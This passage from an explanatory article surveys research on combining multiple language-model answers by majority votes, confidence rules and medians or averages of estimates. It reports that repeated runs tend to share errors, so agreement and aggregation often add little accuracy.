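The largest improvement was about six points, and most changes were close to zero. With 100 questions, the accuracy of a vote has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points, so the test could easily miss a modest gain.

The researchers also tried four other rules: taking the answer with the highest stated confidence, weighting each vote by its confidence, weighting votes by how popular the model expected each answer to be, and picking the answer that got more votes than predicted (the "surprisingly popular" rule). None consistently beat a single answer, even when the researchers pooled all five models' votes.

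The surprisingly popular rule can work well for people. Most people may say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The few who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong. "No" therefore receives more votes than the group predicted, and the rule correctly picks it. Runs of one model are unlikely to include such an informed minority, because they all draw on the same knowledge.

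The expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded questions that leading models could already answer, so those that remained tended to mislead models. We should expect voting to fail on such questions, which helps explain why the scores were low even though guessing would give 50%.

On the situation questions, the majority answer was about 23 or 24 points less accurate than a typical single answer for three of the four models tested. A drop that large requires many fairly close votes, and the leading answer in a close vote should often change in a new sample. Yet it changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. The drop may therefore come from how the researchers processed the replies, so it is poor evidence that voting reduces accuracy.

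Every rule performed about as well as guessing on questions about future events. The models had no access to news, and the prompt asked for only "yes" or "no" without written reasoning. Voting can't supply knowledge a model doesn't have, so this result is weak evidence about systems that search and reason before they answer.

Wang and colleagues gained 17.9 points from voting on answers to mathematics problems, with no checker to filter out the wrong ones. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that combining answers works in mathematics because a checker can do this filtering, but that can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that the right answer to a mathematics problem is often the most common one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' own data fit this, at least for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The most common answer was wrong on only 4–26% of the problems, depending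 on the model. On those problems, 65–87% of the wrong samples gave the same wrong answer, so a vote would rarely have recovered the right one.

### What agreement among runs shows

People often treat agreement among runs as a sign that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, taking the majority answer from 50 samples of one model for each question. The rank correlation between the size of the majority and its correctness was positive in all twelve tests, but it was only 0.20 to 0.59.

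Agreement was especially misleading for GPT-4.1, the largest model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the majority answer was wrong in 28% of cases with that much agreement. Agreement was a better guide for every model on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, probably because many samples are less likely to give the same wrong answer when there are a thousand options instead of four.

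Models may also agree for reasons unrelated to the question. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed several models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, by up to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Reasoning before answering usually improves accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily make agreement between samples more trustworthy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. When more samples give the same wrong answer, a vote makes the model look more certain of it.

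A model's stated confidence was no better a guide in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' experiment. Of the 25 answers, the one with the highest stated confidence was right 49–55% of the time on future events. On the expert questions, gpt-oss-120b's highest-confidence answer was right for only about one of the 35.

Low agreement can still be a useful warning. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026), the best method on a set of 500 questions kept an answer if five runs of the model Phi-4 mostly agreed and otherwise sent the question to a second model. Accuracy rose from 46% to 55%, compared with 48% from voting with one model, though some of that gain may simply come from the second model being better. The paper also describes an "agreement paradox" in which strong agreement among small models was a sign of shared error. That result came from 181 of the questions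 that a smaller model had always got wrong, so they were unusually likely to mislead other models too.

Agreement between samples directly shows that the model's answer is stable. Judging by the ten Discord forecasts, for example, the model's long-run mean is probably between 0.11 and 0.19. Someone who needs no more precision than that can stop sampling, although the mean may still be wrong.

### Two and a half million estimates

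Shared error is easier to measure in estimates of quantities than in votes, because an estimate shows how far off an answer is and in which direction, while a vote shows only whether it is right or wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, ran a large test of this kind with 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave about 2.5 million answers, typically around 350 per model for each question.

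The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, on which an answer ten times too high is as bad as one ten times too low. They averaged the answers from up to thirty runs of the same model. The typical single answer was off by a factor of about 70. Averaging thirty runs reduced the average error by only 1.7% for the median model and 5.4% for the model that improved most. If each model's answers had scattered around the truth, averaging thirty runs would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

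Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between runs (−0.01 to +0.03), as expected if the runs were independent. But the average errors of different models were strongly correlated across questions. The ordinary correlation was 0.83, although a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated it. Measures that limit the influence of those questions gave 0.64–0.67.

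Both findings can be true because runs can scatter independently around an average that is itself wrong, as with repeated forecasts. Suppose the right answer to a question is 1,000, one model's answers scatter around 10,000, and another's scatter around 8,000. Averaging removes the scatter but leaves both models far too high. If both models are too high on some questions and too low on others, the errors in their averages will be strongly correlated across many questions.

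*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) applies a similar distinction to votes. Many runs can agree on a wrong answer because the model has a stable preference for it, even if the runs are otherwise independent.

With a correlation of 0.65, the average errors of fifteen models count as about 1.5 independent ones. All fifteen models also gave estimates that were too high on average across the questions, a shared bias that a correlation doesn't capture. If these biases had been independent, pooling the models should have made the bias smaller by a factor of about 3.9, the square root of 15. Because they all had the same sign, the pooled bias was as large as the models' average bias.

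All fifteen models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, so no weighted average of them could be free of bias in either range. This pattern, which resembles how the casino players compressed large numbers, explained only about a sixth of the error that a model's runs shared on each question.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tried several ways to reduce the shared error. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers about four times as scattered but changed the error of a ten-run team by less than 1%. Three rounds of discussion among copies removed 93% of their disagreement but left the shared error unchanged. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than single-model teams. However, none of 4,928 mixtures of different models was significantly better than a team of the most accurate model.

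These results may understate what repeated runs can do. The models were fairly small, and the researchers turned off any built-in reasoning mode. They also asked the models to write the number before their reasoning, so the written reasoning couldn't influence the estimate. Wang and colleagues relied on different lines of reasoning for variety, but here those had little chance to change the answers.

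### When the median helps a lot

*Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that let the models reason first, found much larger gains. It compared the median of 30 answers at temperature 1 with a single answer at temperature zero. The first of its three question sets asked how many small objects, such as marbles, would fit in various containers. The second asked for 15 figures from 2024, such as Ford's second-quarter sales, and the third for Kamala Harris's share of the presidential vote in each state and Washington, D.C.

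The table shows the average error as a fraction of the true value for four of the ten models, first for the single answer and then for the median.

| Model | Containers | 2024 figures | 2024 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.04 → 1.00 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.82 → 0.64 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.55 → 0.49 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.08 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.80 → 0.81 | 8.54 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.07 |

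The huge improvements come from replacing absurd answers. When asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2024, the small model Mistral-7B answered 0 in nine of its 30 samples because it treated the question as unanswerable. In another sample, it extrapolated from rapid growth and answered $65 billion. The true figure was $21.3 billion, and the answer closest to the median was $25.7 billion. GPT-4, which made fewer such mistakes, barely improved. Probabilities leave less room for absurd answers because they can't go above 1.

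The results for the 2024 figures are less impressive than they look, because every question included a figure from an earlier period. Repeating that figure would have given an average error of 0.085. Most models' medians had average errors between 0.08 and 0.10, so taking the median of thirty samples was about as accurate as repeating the earlier figure.

In the election, taking the median improved most models' forecasts but didn't remove their shared bias towards the Democrats. Donald Trump won 312 electoral votes, but Llama 2 7B's state forecasts added up to 176 for him using single answers and 194 using medians.

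The advantage disappeared in Germany's 2025 election, where the models forecast the Social Democrats' share of the vote in each state. The median beat the single answer for only four of eight models, and GPT-4's error rose from 0.83 with a single answer to 0.96 with the median. The party's national share had fallen from 25.7% in 2021 to 16.4%, so repeating the previous result would have been about 57% too high. The models' medians were off by 55% to 111% on average. The models had the party's results from earlier elections, but their forecasts apparently didn't account for the drop, and drawing more samples couldn't add the missing information.

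Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested the container questions, with their own prompts and mostly newer models. Thirty answers reduced the median model's error by only 2.1%, although one model, gpt-oss-20b, improved by 21.7%. Its answers were unusually scattered, so averaging had more random error to remove. The two studies also measure error differently. Percentage error has no upper limit when a guess is too high, so removing a few absurd guesses greatly reduces it, while a logarithmic scale penalizes those guesses much less.

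This may also matter for a more recent positive result, in Brenne and Meske's *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026). They sent 960 prompts, covering only eight estimation tasks, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Combining answers reduced the average percentage error both within a model and across models, by 37 percentage points at most. Still, these models are much stronger than those Fortuna and Bertalanič tested, so the small gains in the Fermi study may not apply to every model or task.

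Brenne and Meske also found that models gave wider ranges when their estimates were less accurate, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.57, which looks more encouraging than Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' results for stated confidence. But the models may just have given wider ranges for harder tasks. That would help a user decide on which questions to distrust the model, but not which of several runs on the same question to believe.

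### Estimating weights and prices from photographs

*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources of variety. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B looked at 100 photographs each of people, small objects and Amazon products, and estimated the weights of the people and objects and the prices of the products. For the weights, each model answered 15 times at each of five temperatures, which gave 225 answers per photograph across the three models.

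Repeating the question at different temperatures did not significantly improve on asking each model once at temperature zero. Combining the three models did help, as the median of their answers beat 68% of individual answers on average and did reasonably well on every task. A single model was sometimes more accurate, but no model was best throughout. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the median was closer than any model's own estimate.

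The 68% is a modest advantage, because the median of a set of guesses automatically beats about half of them. The models also had to reply with only a number, so here too there was no reasoning that could vary between runs.

For the Amazon products, adding the product's title to the prompt reduced the average error of the three-model median from 88% of the true price to 45%. Without the title, the models often couldn't identify the product from the photograph, however many times they were sampled.
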